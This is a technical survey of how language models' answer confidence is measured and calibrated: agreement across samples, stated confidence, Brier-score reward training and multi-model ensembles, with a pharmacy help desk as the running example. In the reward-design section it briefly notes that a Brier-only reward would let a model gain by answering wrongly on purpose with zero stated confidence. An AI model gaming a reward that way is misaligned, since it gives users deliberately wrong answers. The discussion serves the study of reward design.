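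The other practice is chain-of-thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The final answer to a hard problem isn't predictable from the question alone, so the third step fails. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on grade-school word problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the answers was well below 100%. Instruction-tuned models that did the same were also underconfident on those problems, but overconfident on a set of mostly competition-level ones. A desk would normally use an instruction-tuned model, so it cannot count on the calibration found in base models.

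### Wrong answers that repeat

Ma and colleagues put factual questions to two models, Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, and measured how often the answer was correct when every sampled reply had the same meaning. Of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers, 75.1% were correct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 55.8% on a Chinese set of short factual questions. For ERNIE the figures were 85.9% and 77.0%. All these answers have a semantic entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, so no stricter threshold can remove the errors, which made up 14% to 44% of the answers. Ma and colleagues could partly distinguish correct from incorrect answers by using the model's raw token scores before their conversion into probabilities. On the unanimous questions this gave an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, where entropy can only give 0.5.

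*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces errors of this kind to instruction tuning. The researchers put about 22,000 factual questions to five open base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and to their instruction-tuned versions. They counted a wrong answer as confident if its average token probability was at least 0.95. Each base model made between 38 and 104 confident errors, while each tuned model made between 560 and 2,061. When the researchers drew ten more replies to the questions that produced these errors, the tuned models repeated the same wrong name in 68.4% of cases.

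They also followed one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, through successive stages of training. The last column below follows from their figures:

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After fine-tuning on example responses | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
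| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

If these probabilities were calibrated, at most 5% of the confident answers would be wrong. Only the base model meets that standard. The rise after the first stage suggests that fine-tuning on example responses already harms calibration somewhat, although Huang and colleagues measure token probability here, not agreement. They think the later rise occurs because DPO lacks the balancing point that cross-entropy has. For any pair of responses, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected response widens, without ever reaching a minimum.

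In the same study, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the 0.70 that Ma and colleagues measured for the tuned Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. It may apply mainly to the confident answers, where there is little variation to measure. The study also reports conflicting accuracy results for Mistral-7B. Instruction tuning lowers accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6% in one table but raises it on both datasets in another. The increase in confident errors is probably real despite these problems, because it is large and two annotators confirmed 493 of 500 sampled errors, but the exact AUROC is less reliable.

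A model can also be confidently wrong on a question that it answers correctly when the prompt is worded differently. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They asked the same questions again after introductions in which a child wants help with a school project or two students are taking a test. Some replies were now wrong. The researchers measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and set the threshold that best separated right from wrong replies. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong replies fell on the certain side of that threshold. The models came from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families and had 7 to 27 billion parameters.

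These errors overlapped between the two introductions more than chance would predict. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, with semantic entropy as the measure, the overlap in confident errors (errors common to both, divided by errors in either) was 15.7%, compared with 3.9% expected for random subsets of the wrong replies. The experiment also shows that the 0.74 limit is narrow, since it applies to one exact prompt and a customer who words the question differently gets answers from a different distribution.

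TruthfulQA should be the hardest test, since its questions invite a popular wrong answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy with Qwen2-7B, and between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models. However, the correct and incorrect answers in this test came from the dataset, not from the models. Entropy is a property of the question, and if a correct and an incorrect answer to each question receive the same entropy, the AUROC is 0.5 by construction. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well entropy would sort the models' own answers.

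### Where agreement works

Several of these tests, including TruthfulQA, deliberately select hard cases. Huang and colleagues sampled repeated answers only for questions the model had already answered confidently and wrongly. Simhi and colleagues used introductions that tend to induce errors, and their figure of 10% to 40% is the share of wrong replies that were confident, not the share of confident replies that were wrong. These results show that consistent errors exist, but a desk can't use them to estimate its own error rate.

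Agreement separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well on ordinary question sets. Xiao and colleagues scored each of 30 replies by its average similarity to the others. With their best way of averaging, agreement had a higher AUROC than the model's average token probability on all three datasets they report: 0.85 against 0.75 on CoQA (questions about a passage), 0.80 against 0.74 on TriviaQA, and 0.76 against 0.62 on Spider (database queries).

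They also measured what this ranking is worth to someone who discards the lowest-scoring replies. The last column averages the accuracy of the remaining replies over every possible cut-off, from discarding none to discarding nearly all:

| Dataset | AUROC | Accuracy with nothing discarded | Average accuracy over all cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.85 | 62% | 83% |
| TriviaQA | 0.80 | 35% | 57% |
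| Spider | 0.76 | 21% | 35% |

Newer systems should do better than these accuracies suggest, because the models are old and some of the replies come from very high temperatures. Agreement improved accuracy substantially on every dataset, but on Spider about two thirds of the remaining replies were still wrong on average. Risk-bounded methods can use the same entropy or largest share as their score.

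## Confidence that the model states in words or numbers

Agreement scores take ten or more replies to each question. Asking the model to state how sure it is takes only one, and developers do this in three main ways:

- They ask for a number. For example, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tell the model to give a whole number from 0 to 100, where 25 means a random guess among four options.
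- They rely on a phrase, such as "I'm not certain".
- They show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability of the token "true". Kadavath and colleagues studied this method in 2022.

A stated number is generated text, like the answer it accompanies. After "four weeks", the model might write "95" with probability 0.6 and "60" with probability 0.4, and the desk would see only the number that the software drew. The third method avoids this draw but needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. All three scores depend only on the question, the model and its random draws, so they are the same under key A and key B.

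Language models often state their confidence in round numbers, as people do. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that 91.4% of the confidence values from ordinary chat models on one test were multiples of five. The figure was 61.1% for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. The paper also suggests that if users prefer an assured tone, training on their feedback may teach a model to state higher confidence.

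Training can also set the meaning of a phrase. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write the marker "uncertain" during its reasoning. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the average score is $3.5p$ with the marker and $5p - 2(1-p) = 7p - 2$ without it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher average score when $p$ is below about 0.57. If an unmarked wrong answer scored −5 instead of −2, that threshold would be about 0.77, so the marker would indicate a different level of confidence. After training, 58.7% of wrong answers on six factual datasets came with the marker, up from 38.0%.

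Even a probability taken directly from the model depends on the words before it. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that nine open models gave to their chosen option after writing out their reasoning. In one model, phrases such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence. The researchers then told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. Calibration error fell in seven of the nine models. But it also fell in five of them when the models were told to use the phrases, so the phrases alone can't explain the change. One model's accuracy dropped from 62.0% to 25.1% when it avoided the phrases.

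### Rewarding an honest number

If training shapes stated confidence, it might be possible to train a model to state the right number. This takes labelled answers and a way of marking the number itself. The usual choice is the Brier score, $(q - z)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected score is

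$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 0.9 gives 0.25 and reporting 1 gives 0.30. A score that is best on average when the forecaster reports the true probability is called a proper scoring rule.

Ordinary reasoning training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from this reward:

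$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

Their theorem has two parts. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. Among answers with such honest confidence, it is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Both parts follow from the formula above, because the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

With $q = p$ this leaves $p^2$, which rises with $p$.

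The second part is needed because a model could otherwise earn a high reward by giving wrong answers on purpose. If the Brier score were the whole reward, an absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0, while an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right would earn −0.21 on average. With the correctness term included, the honest answer earns 0.49 on average and the absurd one still earns 0. The problem returns if the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, replaces the Brier score. An honest answer with a 10% chance of being right would then earn $0.1 - 0.325 = -0.225$ on average, less than the absurd answer. Damani and colleagues show that the theorem extends to any bounded proper scoring rule if the correctness term has enough weight.

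The probability $p$ is the share of a set of training questions that the model answers correctly, according to their answer key. A single answer, such as "four weeks", is either right or wrong once the model has written it, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. The uncertainty arises because the model cannot distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. If it gets 70 of 100 such training questions about shelf life right, its best report is 0.7 on every one.

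To read a stated 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right at the help desk, one therefore has to assume that:

- training reached the optimum, or came within a known distance of it;
- the customers' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions;
- the grader who marked the training answers was right.

The theorem establishes none of these, and an outdated answer key would mislead this training just as outdated text misleads a base model.

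### How close training comes

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. On held-out HotpotQA questions, calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% after ordinary training and 62.1% with the new reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number reduced the error only to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

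On six other datasets, the model trained with the new reward had an average calibration error of 0.21. This was much lower than the error after ordinary training (0.46) or for the untrained model (0.40), but seven times the error on HotpotQA. On other datasets, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers to the same question also tended to add up to more than 1, so some of it was too high whatever the correct answer was. The results support the reward as a training method but also show how much the second assumption matters.

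Guo and colleagues later reported similar gains on factual questions. Their reward is $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which is the same formula written differently. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model with that accuracy that reported 0.358 for every answer would have no calibration error, but its Brier score would be 0.23. The trained model's score was lower, at 0.166, so its confidence also helps separate right answers from wrong ones. A help desk would still have to withhold most of the model's answers, because almost two thirds are wrong.

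Training can also stall before it reaches the optimum. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines ten responses per question from three open models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and confidence was mostly high even when the answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so a model that almost never writes "0.5" has little chance to learn when 0.5 is right.

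Suppose a model answers half the questions in some group correctly, and reports a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.5 in the other 1%. In the simplified form of training that Wang and colleagues analyse, the push towards a value equals the probability that the model writes it times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The push towards 0.5 is therefore $0.01 \times 0.20 = 0.002$. If the model wrote each value half the time, the push towards 0.5 would be $0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.05$, about 25 times as strong.

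When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues, calibration error fell but the AUROC did not rise. The model's average confidence moved closer to its average accuracy, but its confidence scores did not become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

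Their remedy is a preparatory stage in which the model practises writing a wide range of confidence values. The target for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own mark, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem in 60% of 50 attempts, the target is 0.8 for each correct attempt and 0.3 for each wrong one, and the targets average 0.6 across all 50. Wang and colleagues report better calibration and ranking on 16 benchmarks with five training methods. This makes the first assumption more plausible, but a developer can check that assumption only by measuring the result on labelled answers.

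### Measured confidence in recent models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models, each three times, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions concern moving objects, a quarter precise arithmetic and a quarter specific words in well-known books. The rest are practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each.

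Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse. The table lists them below the two best models and the volunteer. The last column is calculated from the accuracy. It shows the Brier score of a respondent who is right equally often but reports that accuracy as the confidence for every answer.

| Respondent | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
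|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

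Two models beat the volunteer because they were more accurate, but only by 0.002, which is less than the variation between their own runs. The volunteer had the lowest calibration error, and the volunteer's confidence showed the largest improvement over reporting the same confidence every time.

Scoring worse than the random baseline is also less damning than it sounds, because the guesser has an easier task. The term $p(1-p)$ is smaller for a guesser who is right 25% of the time than for a model that is right 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than the guesser but better than a constant report of its own accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than either, and its stated confidence would have misled anyone who relied on it.

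Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following an analysis plan they had registered in advance. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles and on spotting fabricated answers, but most were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension. Psychologists have long seen this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises because confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder.

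One of the six sets, LifeEval, isolates the effect. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within a given number of years of the actual age. US life tables supply the true probability. For a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

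Five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for six chat models. The reasoning models' guesses had an average success probability of 54.2%, barely above the chat models' 52.8%, so the difference in calibration error comes from the stated confidence. Reasoning training may not be the only cause, because the chat group includes small or older models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Haiku 3.

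Newer reasoning models can still be overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a folder of invented financial documents and asked 41 questions three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 answers. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5, but 82.9% of the answers were right. With irrelevant documents added, it stated a confidence of at least 90 for 118 answers. Confidence for those answers averaged 98.4, and 81.4% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much closer to calibrated. When it stated a confidence of at least 90, its average confidence was 94.5 and 94.8% of its answers were right with only the relevant documents. With irrelevant documents added, the average was 93.5 and 88.9% were right. The true gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is probably somewhat smaller than 16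 or 17 points, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers that used different wording.

The most alarming result is the reversed ranking that Mason and Anand found in small models from four families, where stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.28 to 0.36. They built the questions for this purpose, in five types:

- common facts, such as the capital of France;
- true but implausible facts, such as that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings;
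- plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name;
- obvious inventions, such as a treaty that never existed;
- questions nobody could answer, such as what is in the next room.

The model's stated confidence was moderate on common facts and highest on the plausible invented answers. If the desk reversed a score with an AUROC of 0.28, the AUROC would become 0.72, which is quite useful. But the desk would need labelled answers to know that it should reverse the score.

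### Why the results differ

These studies measure different things. The audit by Sánchez compares average confidence with accuracy, while Mason and Anand measure only ranking. The Brier score combines calibration, ranking and accuracy, so a very accurate model can get the best score without having the best-calibrated confidence.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. Because of the hard-easy effect, the same model can look overconfident on a hard set and underconfident on an easy one. The two studies that include unanswerable questions also agree more than their headline results suggest. Models usually lowered their confidence when a question was visibly unanswerable, as with the kiosk in Madrid or the contents of the next room. In Mason and Anand's test, confidence was highest when a false premise sounded real. A help desk would probably see more of this failure if its customers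 often asked about products that don't exist.

A good result may not carry over to the next set of questions, either. Suppose the desk's model is well calibrated in one month, so that 90% of the answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right. Of these answers, 80% concern storage and are right 95% of the time, while 20% concern doses and are right 70% of the time:

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.90.$$

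The next month, half of these answers are about doses. The model still states 90% and is no worse at either kind of question, but only 82.5% of the answers are right. The desk could use marked answers from the first month to correct a faulty scale, for example by reading a stated 98% as 82%, but that correction would also depend on the mix of questions. To rely on the 90%, the desk must assume that the relation between stated confidence and accuracy stays the same.

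Even if nothing changes, the sample may be too small to give a tight bound. Fable 5's best result in the audit amounts to 92 correct answers out of 97, an error rate of 5.2%. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% upper limit of about 10.5%, twice the observed rate. The 97 answers come from at most 41 different questions, so even 10.5% is probably too low.

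## Disagreement among several models

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time and states high confidence in it, neither asking again nor asking how sure it is will expose the error. Another model may answer differently. The help desk could put each question to several models, which researchers call an ensemble, and lower the score when the answers diverge. Ensembles come in three main kinds:

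- Separately trained models share a design, but each starts from different random weights and usually sees the training text in a different order. For large language models this is very expensive.
- Variants of one model are much cheaper. Dropout switches off a random part of the network on each run. LoRA adapters are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains on top of one shared model.
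- Different vendors' models need no training at all. The desk sends the same question to several companies' models and compares the answers.

Researchers use disagreement mainly to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more data or a larger model could remove. The rest, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from randomness in the outcome. A model whose training data lacked the leaflet for some eye drops has epistemic uncertainty about their shelf life. If a manufacturer sells a tablet both with and without lactose, and a customer doesn't say which version they have, the model's uncertainty about whether it contains lactose is aleatoric, because more training data can't remove it.

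### What pooling removes and what it leaves

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits a model's error into a part that disagreement among models shows and a part that it doesn't. It measures error by cross-entropy loss, which base models are trained to minimise. Even a perfect predictor has some loss, $E$, because text is not fully predictable, but any loss above $E$ is avoidable.

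Now pool $S$ models by averaging their log probabilities and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. If $\bar{L}$ is the average loss of the members and $L_{\text{pool}}$ is the loss of the pool, then

$$\bar{L} - E = (\bar{L} - L_{\text{pool}}) + (L_{\text{pool}} - E).$$

The left side is a member's average avoidable loss. On the right are the loss that pooling removes and the avoidable loss that the pool still has. The equation is true by simple algebra, but it is useful because the part that pooling removes doesn't depend on the right answer. The pool gives answer $y$ the probability

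$$q_{\text{pool}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \ln q_s(y)\Big),$$

where $q_s(y)$ is the probability from model $s$ and $Z$ is the number that makes the total equal one. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides shows that the pool's loss on $y$ is the members' average loss on $y$ plus $\ln Z$. Pooling therefore removes exactly $-\ln Z$, whichever answer is right. This quantity is zero when the models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise, so it measures disagreement.

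Suppose two models assign probabilities to "four weeks" and "two weeks" as the shelf life of the eye drops. One assigns 0.9 and 0.1, and the other assigns 0.6 and 0.4. Then $Z = \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.6} + \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.4} \approx 0.935$ and $-\ln Z \approx 0.07$. The shelf life is a fixed fact, so $E = 0$.

| Right answer | Average loss of the two models | Removed by pooling (visible) | Left in the pool (invisible) |
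|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Two weeks | 1.61 | 0.07 | 1.54 |

The visible part is the same whichever answer is right, but the invisible part is more than six times as large if "two weeks" is right. If both models had given "four weeks" a probability of 0.9, the visible part would be zero. The invisible part would be 0.11 if they were right and 2.30 if they were wrong.

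Zero disagreement is therefore compatible with any amount of error. All the models may have learned the same mistake from the same websites, or models of their size and design may be unable to represent the right prediction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention an extreme case, a model that always predicts each token at its overall frequency in the text. Such a model is perfectly calibrated, and two copies of it would never disagree, although they ignore all the information in the context.

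Both parts of the error shrink as models grow. Across several families of models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the visible part falls roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ is between 0.08 and 0.20. The invisible part falls faster, with exponents from 0.17 to 0.33. In the Delphi family the exponents are 0.200 and 0.326, so a model with ten times as many parameters has about 37% less visible error and 53% less invisible error. Disagreement therefore decreases as models grow but makes up a larger share of their error.

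That is encouraging for ensembles, with some reservations. The estimated share depends on $E$, which nobody can observe directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also treat avoidable loss as epistemic uncertainty only for calibrated models, though they found little miscalibration in the models they tested. More importantly for the desk, the result, like the bounds computed from the training text, concerns errors in predicting the next token, not wrong answers.

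### Ensembles that share their training

Cheap ensembles show less of the error, because their members have most of their training in common. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models together for part of the way, then let copies continue separately on the remaining data in different orders. Compared with fully independent training, the fraction of disagreement lost was about

$$0.857\,(b/T)^{0.445},$$

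where $b/T$ is the shared fraction of the training. Copies that separate halfway through lose about 63% of the disagreement. If they separate with only 10% of the training left, the formula predicts a loss of 82%.

Pairs of LoRA adapters that branched off after 62.5% of the training showed a quarter to half as much disagreement as pairs of full copies that branched off at the same point. The formula implies that the full copies have about 30% of the disagreement between independent models, so the adapters have roughly 8% to 15%. If five adapters agree that the eye drops keep for four weeks, that answer may simply come from the model they share.

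A developer can make models disagree more by penalizing agreement during training. In one test, disagreement rose at every model size, but the individual models got worse and most of the extra benefit of pooling them disappeared. More disagreement is therefore not always a better measure of what the models don't know.

### Voting when errors are independent

A vote among models would come with a guarantee if their errors were independent. Suppose five models answer a yes/no question and each is right 80% of the time. With independent errors, the probability that at least three are right is

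$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 \approx 0.942.$$

If all five models always make the same errors, the vote is right 80% of the time, no more often than a single model. When questions differ in difficulty, the vote's accuracy can fall between this case and the case of independent errors, or below both. In every row below, each model is right on 80% of questions overall. In the two middle rows, the models' errors are independent within each group of questions.

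| Relation between the errors | Majority is right | Wrong answers among unanimous ones |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94.2% | 0.1% |
| Half the questions are easy (each model 100% right) and half are hard (60%) | 84.1% | 0.9% |
| Two thirds are easy (100%) and one third are misleading (40%) | 77.2% | 3.7% |
| Fully shared | 80.0% | 20.0% |

Voting increases the error rate on misleading questions, where each model is more likely to be wrong than right. A common misconception about a medicine could make questions about it misleading in this way. A desk that answers only when all the models agree could have an error rate of 0.1% or 20%, and the models' individual accuracy doesn't determine which.

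If two equally accurate models made independent errors, the desk could almost measure their accuracy without labels. Two such models with accuracy $p$ agree on a yes/no question with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 68% for $p = 0.8$. So if the desk observes 68% agreement, it can solve for $p$. But the equation has two solutions, 0.8 and 0.2, so the desk must also assume that the models do better than guessing. And someone still has to mark answers to check that the errors are independent.

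### Averaging over a prior

Bayesian averaging replaces the independence assumption with the assumption that the truth is a random draw from a prior, which gives each candidate model a weight before anyone looks at the data. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate gave to the observed data, then rescales the weights. These new weights are the posterior, and the prediction is the average of the candidates' predictions, weighted by the posterior. If the assumption holds and the posterior is exact, the prediction is calibrated on average over such draws, meaning that 80% of the answers that get a probability of 0.8 are correct.

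The prior must therefore give the true answer a weight above 0. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.5 to "four weeks", 0.5 to "three months" and 0 to "two weeks". Bayes' rule updates each weight by multiplying it, so "two weeks" stays at 0 whatever the evidence. If most of the training text gives "four weeks", the posterior moves almost entirely to that answer. Models drawn from it then agree, and more data can strengthen their agreement, even if the drops keep for only two weeks.

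The calibration result also requires the posterior to be the one that Bayes' rule gives. No one can compute it exactly for a network with billions of weights, so developers approximate it with a few trained models, dropout or adapters. These approximations may be useful, but the calibration result doesn't apply to them unless someone bounds their error.

#### When disagreement equals the error rate

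Suppose an ensemble is calibrated, whether through Bayesian averaging or for some other reason. Its disagreement then equals its average error rate, as Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*. To see why, take a group of questions on which 70% of the models answer "yes" and 30% answer "no". Two models drawn at random disagree with probability

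$$1 - 0.7^2 - 0.3^2 = 0.42.$$

If "yes" is right for 70% of these questions, a randomly chosen model is wrong with probability $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, which equals the disagreement rate. If "yes" is right for only 40% of them, the disagreement rate is still 0.42 but the error rate is 0.54. In general, two models that each err on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions can disagree on any fraction from 0 to $2\varepsilon$.

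Jiang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks on the same images with different random seeds, then compared each pair's disagreement rate with the error rate of a single network. The error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, which is close for an estimate that uses no labels. The two rates also stayed close under several changes of image style, but not under others, such as when networks trained on photographs were tested on sketches.

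*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) calls the method circular. The gap between error and disagreement is at most the ensemble's calibration error, but measuring that calibration error on new data requires labels. Without labels, one has to assume that calibration carries over from old data. Kirsch and Gal found that calibration worsened as ensemble members disagreed more, even on data like the training data. The estimate is therefore least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when a user most needs to know the error rate.

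They also show that the theorem holds for any single model that outputs probabilities, not only for an ensemble, because "disagreement" here is the error rate that the probabilities predict. On questions where every model agrees, the predicted error rate is zero, so the assumption requires unanimous answers to always be right. That is a strong assumption for models trained on overlapping text, since they may make the same mistakes.

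#### Training a model to report its own ignorance

A developer might try to avoid ensembles by training one model to report its epistemic uncertainty directly. The model would show how firm its probability is by reporting a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible probabilities. The Brier score can reward an honest probability, so perhaps another score could reward an honest second-order distribution.

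Two pharmacists each predict whether the next box of a tablet will contain lactose. One knows that half the boxes do, so she is certain that the probability is 0.5. The other knows that all the boxes are alike but not whether they contain lactose, so he thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only his uncertainty is epistemic. Yet both assign a probability of 0.5 to lactose in the next box, so any rule that scores a report only against that box gives them the same expected score for the same report. No such rule can therefore make honesty the single best policy for both.

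Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) study the weaker requirement that an honest report should score at least as well as any other. They prove that a loss function fails this requirement if it meets either of two conditions, which roughly cover losses that favour overly firm reports and losses that favour overly vague ones. They conclude only that there "seems to be" no suitable loss function, because the two conditions don't cover every loss. In their view, learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior, and the choice of prior affects how much uncertainty the model reports. Training a model to report its epistemic uncertainty therefore still depends on a prior, as Bayesian averaging does.

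### How often models make the same mistake

The best evidence on independence comes from tests with answer keys. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected if wrong options were random |
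|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer have no publicly stated link, yet they chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Evidently, using models from two companies does not ensure that their errors are independent.

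Part of the overlap in the models' errors probably comes from the questions. A good multiple-choice question includes a tempting wrong option that even unrelated people would often choose. Errors with a common cause are not independent, so the overlap still weakens a vote among the models.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, the average model got about 74.6%, and a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. If 15 models with that average accuracy made independent errors, a majority of them would be right about 98% of the time. But when models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

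The vote was better than the average model, and the desk would need labels to learn which model was best. Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answers. That inference is weak, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

In the same data, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5. They may not have given the same wrong answer on those 5, so at most 100 answers were unanimous and at most 5 of those were wrong, compared with 15.7% of the vote's answers overall. But the models were unanimous on no more than a third of the questions. The sample is also small, and for 5 errors in 100 answers the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 10%.

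### Confident errors that a second model exposes

Multiple-choice tests may understate the value of disagreement, because they offer few wrong answers. In open-ended tasks, two models that are both wrong can more easily give different answers. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*. They ran model-written programs on test inputs and grouped those with identical outputs, much as semantic entropy groups replies with the same meaning. Among easy programming problems for which at least three of six programs were wrong, five or more gave the same wrong outputs in 31% of cases when GLM4-9B wrote all six, and in 49% when Qwen3-8B did. When each model wrote three of the programs, the figure was 6%.

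Some of this drop is automatic. If one model solves a problem and the other always fails, the mixed sample can't contain five matching wrong programs. But that is also how a second model helps, since the split reveals that something is wrong. In the entropy of the mixed sample, the effect appears as a separate term:

$$H_{\text{mixed}} = \text{average entropy within each model} + \text{disagreement between models}.$$

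Suppose each of two models always produces a single program. If the two programs behave differently, the average entropy within each model is 0 and the disagreement is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If both programs have the same wrong behaviour, both terms are 0.

Wei and colleagues then used entropy to decide which programs to accept. At a threshold that let through 5% of the wrong programs, they accepted 39.6% of the correct ones using entropy from Qwen3-8B alone and 72.5% after adding GLM4-9B. The error rate among accepted programs still depends on the base risk, which is the share of all programs that are wrong. With both models, the error rate is 6.5% if the base risk is 50% and about 22% if it is 80%.

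The benefit depended on which models were paired. Pairing models from different families strengthened the correlation between entropy and correctness from −0.67 to −0.74 in one case and from −0.60 to −0.71 in another. Pairing two Qwen models strengthened it by only about 0.02 to 0.03, and pairing gpt-oss-120B with the smaller gpt-oss model did not strengthen it.

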